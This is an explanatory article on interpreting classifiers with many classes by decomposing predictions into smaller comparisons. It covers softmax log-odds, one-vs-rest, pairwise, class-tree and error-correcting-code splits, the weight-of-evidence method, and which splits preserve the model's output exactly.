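# Explaining classifiers with many classes by splitting the task into smaller decisions

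## What a many-class classifier computes and how its task can be split

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", match a photograph to a species of bird, or match a patient's symptoms to a disease. The list can be very long. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is a standard test for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes in its usual version, and a language model picks each next piece of text from tens of thousands of candidates. One way to explain a choice from such a list is to split it into smaller choices, each between two or a few options, and explain those one at a time. The choice can be split in several ways, which can give different explanations of the same prediction.

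In an invented example, a diagnosis model with four classes gives one patient a probability of 0.5 for flu, 0.2 for a cold, 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.1 for strep throat.

### From logits to probabilities

A neural network does not produce such probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For K classes with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

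p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 1.61, 0.69, 0.69 and 0 would give the patient's probabilities, because their exponentials are 5, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 10. So would logits of 101.61, 100.69, 100.69 and 100. Adding the same amount c to every logit changes no probability, since the extra factor cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_k) / (exp(c) · Σ exp(z_j)) = p_k.

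Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that the amount c can vary from one input to the next, as long as it is the same for every class. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents select tools, proves the converse, that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by the same amount for every class.

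The output therefore depends only on the differences between logits, so a single logit carries no information about it by itself. The log-odds of class a against class b, ln(p_a/p_b), equal z_a − z_b because the softmax total cancels in the division. For the patient, the log-odds of flu against a cold are ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, which equals the logit difference 1.61 − 0.69.

Some models are an exception because they squash their logits before the softmax, for instance with a tanh curve that keeps them within a fixed range. A shared shift made before the squashing becomes unequal after it, as *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows, and can then change the predictions. In such a model, the relevant logits are the ones that enter the softmax.

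### Why two classes are the easy case

With only two classes, the softmax formula reduces to p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))). The difference between the logits, z_1 − z_2, determines both probabilities, so an explanation only has to account for that one number. Class 1 is more probable if the difference is positive, and class 2 if it is negative. Anything in the input that raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount.

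With K classes there are K − 1 free numbers, so three for the patient and 999 for ImageNet. The question "How strongly does the model favour flu?" now has several correct answers, depending on which classes flu is compared with. The log-odds of flu are 0.92 against a cold, 0.92 against pneumonia, and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 against strep throat. Against all three combined, they are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The model therefore gives flu five times the probability of strep throat, but the same probability as not-flu.

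The reasons behind the figures also differ. Suppose the patient's cough adds 1 to the logits of flu, cold and pneumonia and nothing to the logit of strep throat. Without the cough, the log-odds of flu against a cold stay at 0.92. They fall from 1.61 to 0.61 against strep throat, and from 0 to about −0.30 against everything else pooled. So the cough is irrelevant to the diagnosis of flu, strong evidence for it, or weak evidence for it, depending on which alternative the person asking has in mind.

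### Attributions, surrogates and two kinds of faithfulness

The cough's three numbers are attributions, which are scores for how much a feature of the input or an internal part of the model contributed to an output. One way to get them is to remove a feature and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based methods, which Lerma and Lucas describe, compute how fast a chosen score (a logit or a probability) changes when each input or internal unit changes slightly, and treat that rate as a measure of the unit's impact. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap laid over the image.

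A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a weighted sum of features or a small decision tree, that a researcher fits to imitate a complex one and then interprets in its place.

Both are usually post-hoc methods, applied after training without changing the model. In their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that post-hoc explanations may not match the true rationale for a prediction. The match between an explanation and what the model does is usually called faithfulness, but "what the model does" can mean two things.

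An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tests for this by selecting words from a text as the explanation for a class, giving the model those words, and recording how often it then predicts that class. For the first class of one two-class task, the model did so 98.09% of the time. That is a good score, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the words to the class. Faithfulness to mechanism is stricter, because the explanation must identify the internal parts and steps that produce the output.

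An experiment by Lerma and Lucas shows that heatmaps computed from the logits can change when the probabilities do not. They took VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet, and added the same quantity to every logit, equal to ten times the summed activity of the units in the top left corner of its final pooling layer. Because of the cancellation shown above, no probability changed for any image. When they ran Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based heatmap method, on the logits, the heatmaps highlighted the top left corner of the picture whether the object was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

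The altered network gives the same outputs as the original but differs internally. The corner does affect every logit in the altered network, so the distorted heatmap correctly describes an internal quantity, but it is useless for explaining why the network answered "soccer ball". The undistorted heatmap correctly explains the answer but doesn't show that the network was altered.

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that ordinary weights leave the same freedom even when nobody has tampered with them. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a given image feature leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature brighter or fainter in every class's heatmap. Log-odds avoid this problem because the shared term cancels, both in the difference between two logits and in the comparison of one class with all the others pooled. But log-odds still describe outputs, so an explanation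 of them needs separate evidence before it counts as an account of mechanism.

### Five ways to split the task

The simplest split is one-vs-rest. For each class, the question is whether the input belongs to that class or to any other. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 such questions, though a reader who cares only about the winning class needs just one. "The rest" can be defined in more than one way. The log-odds of 0 for flu compare its probability with the sum of the other classes' probabilities. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead defines its winner-vs-all comparison as the winner's score minus the next-highest score, which is 0.92 for the patient's logits.

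Pairwise comparison sets one class against one other and ignores the rest. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 classes form 499,500, of which 999 involve the winning class. The comparisons are highly redundant, because the 1,000 class probabilities contain only 999 free numbers. When a separate model estimates each pair, the estimates can be inconsistent. *Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, by Hastie and Tibshirani, gives an example in which class 1 beats class 2 with probability 0.9, class 2 beats class 3 with probability 0.7, and class 3 beats class 1 with probability 0.6. No set of three class probabilities fits all three estimates. Their method searches for the closest fit, which here is 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28. Comparisons computed from a single softmax cannot form such a cycle, because each is a difference between two fixed logits.

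A class tree divides the classes into groups, then divides each group, until one class remains at the end of every branch. The two-way version is called a "nested dichotomy" in the machine-learning literature. *Hierarchical Multiclass Decompositions with Application to Authorship Determination* (El-Yaniv and Etzion-Rosenberg, 2010) notes that a two-way tree with K leaves has K − 1 branching points, so 1,000 classes need 999. In a balanced tree, the path to any one class passes through about 10 of them, since ten halvings can separate 1,024 classes. In a lopsided tree that splits off one class at a time, the longest path passes through all 999. To get a prediction, one can take the likelier branch at each point, or multiply the probabilities along every path and pick the class with the largest product. If the patient's tree first separates flu and cold from pneumonia and strep throat, the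 branch to flu and cold has probability 0.7, the branch from there to flu has probability 0.71, and their product is the 0.5 that the model gave for flu.

Someone has to choose which tree to use, and there can be many. Four classes allow 15 different two-way trees and six allow 945, according to Dix-Matthews, Hodkiewicz and Polpo (2026) in *ndscape*. They fitted all 945 trees to a data set of 214 glass samples in six classes, training a separate two-class model at each branching point. Accuracy on held-out samples ranged from 36.9% to 63.1%, though some of that spread is surely luck, because the held-out set had only about 65 samples. Still, trees that first split off one type of building glass averaged 57.7%, while those that first split off another type averaged 43.8%. This suggests that the first split matters a good deal when each split has its own trained model.

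Binary codes need the fewest questions. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri give each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Each position is a yes-or-no question that divides the classes into two groups. The system answers every question and picks the class whose codeword differs from the answers in the fewest places. One of their examples is a six-question code for handwritten digits whose questions have plain meanings, such as whether the digit contains a vertical line, a closed curve, or a curve open to the left. The codeword for 4 is 110000, and the system still picks 4 if the answers are 110001.

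Dietterich and Bakiri wanted accuracy, and the meaningful code, though it looks ideal for explanation, is fragile. Its codewords for 4 and 5 differ in one place, so one wrong answer can turn one digit into the other. They instead propose a 15-question code in which any two codewords differ in at least seven places, which is enough to correct up to three wrong answers. Its questions group the digits so as to keep the codewords far apart, and the groups don't correspond to any visible feature of a digit. Codes of this sort also make each question harder to answer. In a test on printed letters, the decision trees that answered such a code's questions had 1,606 leaves on average, compared with 242 for trees that answered one-vs-rest questions, so they would be harder for a person to read.

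Telling 1,000 classes apart takes at least ten yes-or-no questions. A code that includes every possible grouping has 2^999 − 1 questions, which is too many to be practical. With only ten questions, some codewords must differ in just one place. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, tested codes on image features from data sets with up to 1,000 classes and found that codes with this property do worse as the number of classes grows.

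The last split, a few-output restriction, keeps a small chosen set of classes and explains the choice within it. There is one question per chosen set, however many classes the model has. If the set is flu, cold and pneumonia, the patient's probabilities rescale to 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, and strep throat is dropped. With two classes, the restriction is a single pairwise comparison. Even-Zohar and Roth, in *A Sequential Model for Multi-Class Classification*, complained that most studies of language tasks with many classes began from a small set of candidates, typically two, and so skipped the stage of finding the candidates. The same complaint applies to explanation. If the chosen set is cold and strep throat, cold gets 0.67, and the explanation omits flu, the diagnosis the model favoured.

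| Split | Questions for K classes | For 1,000 classes | A question about the patient | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-rest | K | 1,000 | Flu, or anything else? | log-odds 0 |
| Pairwise comparison | K(K − 1)/2 | 499,500 | Flu, or strep throat? | log-odds 1.61 |
| Class tree (two-way) | K − 1 | 999, about 10 on a balanced path | Flu or cold, against pneumonia or strep throat? | log-odds 0.85 |
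| Binary codes | at least log2 K, rounded up | at least 10 | Flu or pneumonia, against cold or strep throat? | log-odds 0.85 |
| Few-output restriction | one per chosen set | 1 | Flu, cold or pneumonia? | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 |

Only some of these splits let a reader recover the model's full output exactly. Whether a split allows this is separate from how many questions it needs.

### From training method to explanation

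None of the five ways of splitting the task was originally meant for explanation. Several successful learning algorithms of the 1990s, including support vector machines, separate only two classes and have no obvious extension to more. Researchers worked around this by training one two-class model per question and combining the answers. *Reducing Multiclass to Binary* (Allwein, Schapire and Singer, 2000) puts one-vs-rest, pairwise comparison and binary codes into a common notation, a table with a row for each class and a column for each question. Entries of +1 and −1 mark the two sides of a question, and 0 means that the class is left out of that question.

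The debate in that literature was about accuracy, and it was never quite settled. Allwein and colleagues found one-vs-rest easy to beat, though the best alternative depended on the problem. Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, replied that one-vs-rest is as accurate as any other scheme if the two-class models are well tuned. Mills (2019), in *Optimizing class partitioning in multi-class classification using a descriptive control language*, tried eight strategies on eight data sets and judged pairwise comparison suitable for most of them. These results are of limited help to a reader who wants an explanation, because they measure how well the combined answers predict, and a split can predict well even when its separate questions make no sense to anyone.

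The use of splitting to explain classifiers developed piecemeal. *Pairwise coupling of convolutional neural networks for better explicability of classification systems* (2019) names explicability as a goal in its title, although two of the advantages it gives for pairs are the old ones, easier training and better-balanced data. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution, distinguishes between why an input belongs to its class and not to any other, and why it does not belong to one particular other class. *Explainable prediction of Qcodes for NOTAMs using column generation* (2022) uses one-vs-rest to learn a readable logical rule for each code that applies to notices for pilots. When several rules are true for the same notice, the system lists all the matching codes as candidates. For trees, *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) argues that stepwise inference makes a model more interpretable because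 each branching point has its own task.

When these schemes are used for training, each question is answered by its own trained model. When they are used to explain an existing classifier, every answer has to come from that classifier's single set of logits. Oh and Noh's remedy for misleading heatmaps falls between the two. They copy the final layers of a trained network, retrain the copy to give a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and draw the heatmaps from the copy, while the original softmax still names the class. The heatmaps no longer shift with a constant shared across the logits, but they explain the retrained copy, whose weights differ from those of the original layers that chose the class.

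## Explaining a prediction by ruling out groups of classes

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose a way to split the explanation of a trained classifier into steps without retraining it. The method starts with all the classes and rules out one group after another until only the predicted class remains. At each step, it shows how much each feature of the input favours the classes it keeps over the classes it drops. They justify this approach by pointing to how people explain things to each other.

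### The argument from human explanation

This method draws on two ideas from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton argued that people explain by contrast, as when a doctor says that a fever fits flu better than a cold. Carl Hempel described explanations as a series of simple statements that build on one another. For example, a fever might rule out a cold and leave bronchitis or pneumonia, and chills might then point to pneumonia.

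Most attribution methods score all the features at once in favour of the predicted class, with every other class as the implied alternative. A reader learns little from that comparison when there are many classes. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. Most of those diseases don't cause a cough, so a cough would look like strong evidence for flu, even though it didn't help separate flu from a cold in the earlier example.

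They draw five principles from this literature. An explanation should be contrastive, meaning that it explains why the model predicted one class instead of another. It should be exhaustive, with a reason against every alternative. It should be modular, made of simple parts, and those parts should use quantities that people easily understand. Finally, it should be parsimonious and include only the most relevant facts. An earlier version of the work, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), had a slightly different list. In place of understandable quantities, it had the principle of keeping base rates (how common each class is overall) separate from the evidence in the input. The 2021 method still does this.

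The principles conflict with each other. Giving a separate reason against each of 999 rivals is exhaustive but hardly parsimonious, and ruling classes out in groups is a compromise. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which reviews research from the same fields, concludes that answers to why-questions need to be contrastive, selective and socially interactive. Selectivity is hard to reconcile with exhaustiveness, since a patient who asks why the diagnosis is flu and not a cold doesn't need the case against strep throat. The argument also assumes that explanations of machines should share the habits of human explanation, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge. People often give each other explanations that are satisfying but wrong, so an explanation that resembles a human one isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

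### Weight of evidence

The quantity shown at each step is the weight of evidence. Alan Turing used it in wartime codebreaking, as his colleague I. J. Good recounts in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is the change that e makes to the log-odds of h:

woe(h : e) = ln [ O(h | e) / O(h) ].

Here O(h) = P(h) / P(not h) is the odds of h before the evidence, and O(h | e) is the odds after it. By Bayes' rule, P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e), and the same formula holds for not-h. Dividing one by the other cancels P(e) and gives an equivalent definition, the log ratio of two likelihoods:

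woe(h : e) = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight of evidence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This means a fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it. Evidence with a negative weight counts against the hypothesis. To compare flu only with a cold, one replaces "not h" with the cold in the likelihood formula.

Rearranging the first definition gives

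posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence.

So a classifier's log-odds mix how common the classes are with what this particular input shows. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues separate the two because people combine them badly. In a classic study that the 2019 version cites, most of the doctors overestimated a patient's probability of breast cancer about tenfold.

A weight measures how much the evidence changes the odds of a claim, but the claim's final probability also depends on its starting odds. In the discussion printed with Good's survey, the philosopher T. Seidenfeld objected with an example of two trials that usually produce exactly one success. Learning that the first trial succeeded raises the probability that both did from 0.05 to 0.1, and lowers the probability that the second did from 0.5 to 0.1. But once the first result is known, "both succeeded" and "the second succeeded"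 are the same claim, so the evidence seems to count both for and against it. Good replied that the two claims started from different odds, and that each weight has to be added to the claim's prior log-odds. A reader of an explanation therefore needs to see the prior log-odds next to the weights, and the method shows them.

Weights also add up over features. For evidence with parts e_1 to e_n,

woe(h / h′ : e) = Σ ln [ P(e_i | e_1, …, e_(i−1), h) / P(e_i | e_1, …, e_(i−1), h′) ],

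where h′ is the alternative. Each feature's share takes the earlier features as given, so the shares can depend on the order, though the total can't.

It is debatable whether log-odds are easy to understand. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people's confidence was proportional to log-odds. The tutorial for their tool describes a weight below 1.15 (an odds ratio of about 3) as not worth mentioning, one up to 2.3 (about 10) as substantial, one up to 4.61 (about 100) as strong, and anything higher as decisive. This scale uses natural logarithms, but the same tutorial gives the logarithm of 2 as 0.30, which is the base-10 value, so the units are evidently easy to mix up.

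### The algorithm

The algorithm needs an input, the class that the model predicted for it, and the list of classes. It then repeats four stages:

1. Choose a smaller group of classes that includes the predicted one, and drop the rest.
2. Compute the prior log-odds of the kept group against the dropped group.
3. Go through the features in order, compute the weight of evidence of each for the kept group against the dropped group, and add up the weights.
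4. Show the prior log-odds, the weights and their total. If the kept group has more than one class, start again with that group as the list.

No round can rule out the predicted class, because stage 1 always keeps it. Even-Zohar and Roth also narrow the set of classes in steps, but their classifier does so to find the answer, and once a filter removes a class, all later filters give it probability zero. A poor choice of classes to remove can therefore change their system's prediction, but it can only make an explanation less useful.

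If the classes have a natural grouping, such as viral and bacterial diseases, stage 1 follows it. Otherwise the algorithm looks for the group U within the current list V that maximises

woe(U / rest of V : x) − R(U),

where x is the input and R(U) is a penalty proportional to | |U| − |V|/2 |^p, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The vertical bars around U and V denote the number of classes in each, and p sets how sharply the penalty grows. The penalty is zero when U contains exactly half the classes.

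The patient from the previous section shows why the penalty matters. The model gave flu a probability of 0.5, a cold 0.2, pneumonia 0.2 and strep throat 0.1. If all four are equally common beforehand, flu alone, against the other three, has prior log-odds of ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 and posterior log-odds of 0, so the total weight of evidence is 1.10. For flu and cold together, against the other two, the total is 0.85. Without a penalty, the algorithm could therefore isolate flu at once and produce the one-shot explanation it is supposed to avoid. If groups of one or three carry a penalty of 1, the score for flu alone falls to 0.10, below the even split's 0.85. Halving the list each time takes about log2 k steps for k classes, as in a balanced class tree.

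However, the formula doesn't take medical knowledge into account. Flu and pneumonia also have a combined probability of 0.7, so that pair gets the same score as flu and cold but would lead to a different explanation. The search is also a problem when there are many classes. Four classes allow seven candidate groups in the first round, and each further class roughly doubles the number, so someone would have to supply a grouping or a way to shorten the search.

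In stage 3, the features can be ordered by a known pattern of dependence, by the size of their weights, or at random. When an input has thousands of features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues first group them, for example into image patches or sets of related symptoms, and then compute one weight per group.

The likelihoods are the hardest part, because weight of evidence requires the probability of the symptoms given the disease, whereas most classifiers, including softmax networks, compute only the probability of the disease given the symptoms. Naive Bayes is an exception. It assumes the features are independent within each class and estimates how likely each feature value is in that class. For a black-box classifier, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the likelihoods with a second model, fitted to inputs paired with the classifier's predictions. They need to fit it only once, whereas LIME,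 a widely used explanation method, fits a new surrogate model for every prediction.

Still, the second model is a surrogate. The classifier's probabilities and the priors determine the total weight at each step, but the surrogate determines how that total is divided among the features. An explanation could therefore match the classifier's outputs for groups of classes and still be wrong about how much each symptom contributed. Even if it is right about the symptoms, it doesn't describe the classifier's internal mechanism.

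The 2019 version tested the black-box approach on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The method divided each image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and used a second neural network to estimate the likelihoods. In the example shown, one step compares 4 and 9 with 3 and 7, and the squares with high weights cover parts of the image that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one image.

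When there are many features, stage 4 can hide the weak ones. The suggested rule of thumb, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues credit to Good, is to show only weights above 2 or below −2. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

### The patient's diagnosis in two steps

To see what the steps add, suppose the diagnosis model is a naive Bayes classifier with only two symptoms, a fever and a runny nose, and the patient has both. The likelihoods below are invented, chosen to reproduce the model's four probabilities when the priors are equal.

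| Probability of the symptom | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Strep throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Runny nose | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first step compares the viral diseases, flu and cold, with the other two, which count as bacterial here. The second step compares flu with cold. The last row of the next table gives the one-shot explanation for comparison.

| Comparison | Prior log-odds | Fever | Runny nose, given the fever | Posterior log-odds |
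|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral against bacterial | 0 | −0.470 | 1.317 | 0.847 |
| Flu against cold | 0 | 1.386 | −0.470 | 0.916 |
| Flu against everything else | −1.099 | 0.288 | 0.811 | 0 |

In the one-shot explanation, both symptoms favour flu. The two-step explanation is more informative. It first shows that the runny nose is evidence for a viral disease, even though the fever is evidence against one. It then shows that the fever favours flu over a cold, even though the runny nose favours the cold. A doctor could check each of these statements. However, the totals of 0.847 and 0.916 are not worth mentioning on the tutorial's scale, and a display threshold of 2 would hide every symptom, so a fixed threshold is unhelpful when the prediction is close.

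In the first step, unlike the second, each symptom's weight depends on the order in which the symptoms are considered. Taking the runny nose before the fever changes their weights to 1.466 and −0.619, although the sum is still 0.847. Adding the weights that each symptom would have on its own gives −0.470 + 1.466 = 0.996 instead of the correct 0.847. The symptoms are independent within each disease but not within the viral group, because a viral patient with a fever probably has flu and is therefore less likely to have a runny nose. Good notes that simple addition usually requires both hypotheses to be single ones, not mixtures.

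*Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, gives a stronger result. If there are more than two hypotheses, and the pieces of evidence are independent both under each hypothesis and under its negation, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. So with many classes, we can safely add up evidence without regard to order when comparing two single classes, but this generally fails for groups.

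The notebook that accompanies the 2021 paper includes a longer example, in which a trained random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) assigns news articles to one of six sections. The model gave one article a 0.75 probability of belonging to business. The first step of the explanation ruled out entertainment, lifestyle and technology, leaving business, social media and world news, with prior log-odds of 0.03 and a weight of evidence of 1.96. The second step ruled out world news (prior 0.02, evidence 3.74), and the third ruled out social media (prior 1.00, evidence 0.92). Because the data contained far fewer social media articles than business articles, the prior contributed more than half of the log-odds in the last step, which a display of the evidence alone would not have shown.

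The log-odds of the three steps correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.87, which multiply to give the forest's 0.75. This agreement doesn't show that the feature weights are accurate, since they come from a separate naive Bayes estimator. The notebook enables the "total_woe_correction" option, which presumably adjusts the estimator's totals to fit the forest.

### Tests of estimation and robustness

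Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ran two experiments on the weights. One tested whether they could recover a black box's weights from a limited number of samples. They generated artificial data sets with different numbers of features and trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 examples from each. This classifier assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, and they chose it because they could compute its true weights. They then treated it as a black box, fitted an estimator to its predictions on separate examples, and compared the estimated weights with the true ones on ten test inputs. They measured the squared error and how well the estimates ranked the features. The estimates improved with more examples and worsened gradually with more features.

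This was about the easiest case possible, because the estimator was also Gaussian naive Bayes and its assumptions matched the classifier's exactly. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues say they did this on purpose, to isolate the error from small samples, and that the experiment doesn't measure the error from a wrong model. For a neural network or a random forest, the error from a wrong model may well be larger, and more samples would not remove it.

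The other experiment tested whether small changes to an input cause large changes in its explanation. For an input x_0 with explanation E(x_0), they searched nearby inputs x for the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x_0)‖ / ‖x − x_0‖.

A very large value means the explanation is unstable, and a value near zero means it hardly responds to the input. They treated 1 as the reference and preferred values somewhat below it. They again used a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, this time on standard data sets, with ten runs on each. On all but one of the data sets, weight of evidence was on average at least as close to the ideal as LIME and SHAP, another common attribution method.

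That comparison is hard to interpret because the ratio depends on the units of the explanation. Weight of evidence is in log-odds, while LIME and SHAP attribute probabilities. Switching from natural to base-10 logarithms would divide the ratio for weight of evidence by 2.3. A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. Both experiments scored the weights of single features, so neither tested whether several steps explain a prediction better than one. For evidence on that question, the paper relies on interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, most of whom answered questions correctly using the stepwise explanations.

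### Stated limits and later uses

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models that compute likelihoods themselves, models whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, and classifiers with many classes. Even for these, they require that the likelihoods be available or possible to estimate accurately, and that users understand log-odds. They consider the method's use on images limited until estimation improves. They acknowledge that other ways of grouping the classes or features would produce different explanations, and leave that question to later work.

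Later uses mostly keep the weight of evidence and drop the sequence of steps. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, apply the weight of evidence to house prices in three classes (low, medium and high) and compare each class with the other two. They note that an earlier tool, ExplainD, had already used it to explain naive Bayes classifiers with two classes. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to recognisable concepts in images, so users can see the evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer.

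Both follow a proposal in Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a system should give evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user wants to examine, and need not recommend an answer. The sequential algorithm instead starts from the model's prediction and gives evidence only for it. Under Miller's proposal, the patient's doctor could ask about pneumonia first.

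Le and colleagues also let the user discount evidence. If dense hair in a skin image has a high weight but no medical relevance, a clinician can set its importance to zero. But their formula for the total adds up the weights that each feature has on its own. With three classes, this leads to Jaynes's problem, because the alternative to each class is a mixture of the other two. In the invented example with four diseases, the same formula would give flu a total of 0.60 instead of the correct 1.10. It would also rank a cold above pneumonia, although the model gives them equal probabilities.

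## Which splits preserve the model's output exactly

A split is exact if a reader could rebuild all K of the model's probabilities from its answers. In the news article example, the probabilities from the three steps multiplied to 0.75, the same probability the random forest gave. Every class tree is exact if its answers come from the classifier's probabilities, and some other splits are exact too. An exact split is faithful to the model's outputs, but it doesn't show how the model produced them internally.

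### Comparing every class with one fixed class

K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but the log-odds for the K − 1 pairs that include a chosen reference class are enough to recover every probability. If class K is the reference, the log-odds of class k against it are l_k = ln(p_k/p_K), so l_K = 0 and the exponential of l_k is p_k/p_K. Because the probabilities sum to one, these exponentials sum to 1/p_K, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives p_k. This is the softmax formula with log-odds in place of logits. With strep throat as the reference, the patient's log-odds equal the logits in the first example (1.61, 0.69, 0.69 and 0), so they give the same probabilities.

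Every other comparison follows by subtraction. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews the same mathematics for data made of proportions, such as the chemical composition of soil. The 52 elements in its main data set form 1,326 pairs, but only 51 of the pairs' log-ratios are independent.

The pairs needn't all share one class, as long as they connect all the classes. Flu against cold, cold against pneumonia, and pneumonia against strep throat would also work. The three pairs among flu, cold and pneumonia would not, because none of them includes strep throat.

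The choice of reference doesn't affect what a reader can recover, but it does affect measures of an effect's size. Suppose again that a cough adds 1 to the logits of flu, cold and pneumonia. With strep throat as the reference, three log-odds rise by 1, but with flu as the reference, only the log-odds of strep throat change, by −1. If we measure the cough's importance by the square root of the summed squares of these changes, we get 1.73 in the first case and 1 in the second, even though the probabilities are the same in both. Greenacre and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by comparing distances between 6,799 soil samples based on one reference element with distances based on all pairs of elements. The correlation between the two was 0.990 with aluminium as the reference and 0.963 with silicon. Aluminium was the best of all 52 elements, so a reference chosen without such a search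 could give a lower correlation.

One-vs-rest is also exact, since each answer converts directly into the probability of its class. Binary codes are exact only if they use enough questions. Two questions, "flu or cold?" and "flu or pneumonia?", give each of the patient's four diseases its own codeword, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on both. But those answers would be the same if the probabilities were 0.6 for flu, 0.1 for cold, 0.1 for pneumonia and 0.2 for the fourth disease, which are not the model's actual probabilities. Because the four probabilities sum to 1, three of them can vary freely, and two answers are not enough to determine three values.

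### Multiplying along a class tree

At each branching point of a class tree, the probability of a branch is the total probability of the classes on it, divided by the total for all the classes still under consideration. Let G_0 be the full list of classes, and let G_1, G_2 and so on be the shrinking groups on the path to class k, with G_m containing only k. The product along the path is

[P(G_1)/P(G_0)] × [P(G_2)/P(G_1)] × … × [P(G_m)/P(G_(m−1))] = p_k.

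Each intermediate total cancels, and P(G_0) is 1. The argument works for any grouping, so a tree that makes no medical sense is as exact as a sensible one, and exactness doesn't help in choosing a tree.

The model's exact output can be recovered from the whole tree, but not from the path to the predicted class alone. For the patient, that path has two steps, viral against bacterial and then flu against cold. They give the probabilities of flu (0.5) and a cold (0.2) and the total for the bacterial diseases (0.3), but not how that total divides between pneumonia and strep throat.

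Uncertainty divides over a tree in a similar way. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured the uncertainty of a distribution by its entropy, H(p) = Σ p_k log2(1/p_k), in bits. One of the requirements that led him to this formula is a grouping rule. If a choice happens in stages, its entropy must equal the entropy of the first stage plus the entropy of each later choice, weighted by the probability of having to make it. For the patient,

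1.761 = 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.863 + 0.3 × 0.918.

The left side is the entropy of the four diseases. The right side contains the entropies of viral against bacterial, flu against cold, and pneumonia against strep throat. The first question, viral or bacterial, accounts for half of the uncertainty. A tree that began with "flu or anything else?" would account for 1 bit at the first question and leave 0.761 bits for the remaining questions. The choice of tree changes how much uncertainty each question accounts for, but not the total.

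### What an error at one branching point costs

An explanation may get some of the answers wrong. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities q that it implies are from the model's probabilities p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k log2(p_k/q_k).

Both p_k and q_k are products along the same path, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term for each branch on the path. Adding up over the classes, a branch's term appears once for every class beyond it, with that class's probability as its weight. Collecting the terms at each branching point v gives the chain rule,

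D(p‖q) = Σ_v P(v) · D(p_v‖q_v),

where P(v) is the probability that the model gives to all the classes below v, and p_v and q_v are the model's and the explanation's branch probabilities there. The total error is each branching point's own error, weighted by how often the model reaches it.

Suppose an explanation matches the model's probabilities for viral against bacterial and for pneumonia against strep throat, but assigns equal probabilities to flu and cold within the viral branch. The model's probabilities in that branch are 0.714 for flu and 0.286 for cold, and their divergence from an even split is 0.137 bits. The viral branch has probability 0.7, so the total error is 0.7 × 0.137 = 0.096 bits. Comparing the model's four class probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1) directly with the explanation's (0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1) gives the same result.

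The weights can hide serious mistakes in unlikely branches. An explanation that reversed the probabilities of the two bacterial diseases, making strep throat twice as likely as pneumonia, would have an error of 0.333 bits at that split but only 0.100 bits in total. Giving flu and cold equal probabilities would produce about the same total error, although the first explanation gets the order of two diseases wrong. The total is therefore a poor guide for a doctor worried about a rare but dangerous disease.

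Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, proves that any measure that obeys the chain rule is a multiple of KL divergence if it meets three mild conditions: it does not depend on the order of the classes, it is zero for identical distributions, and it satisfies a technical condition that rules out pathological functions.

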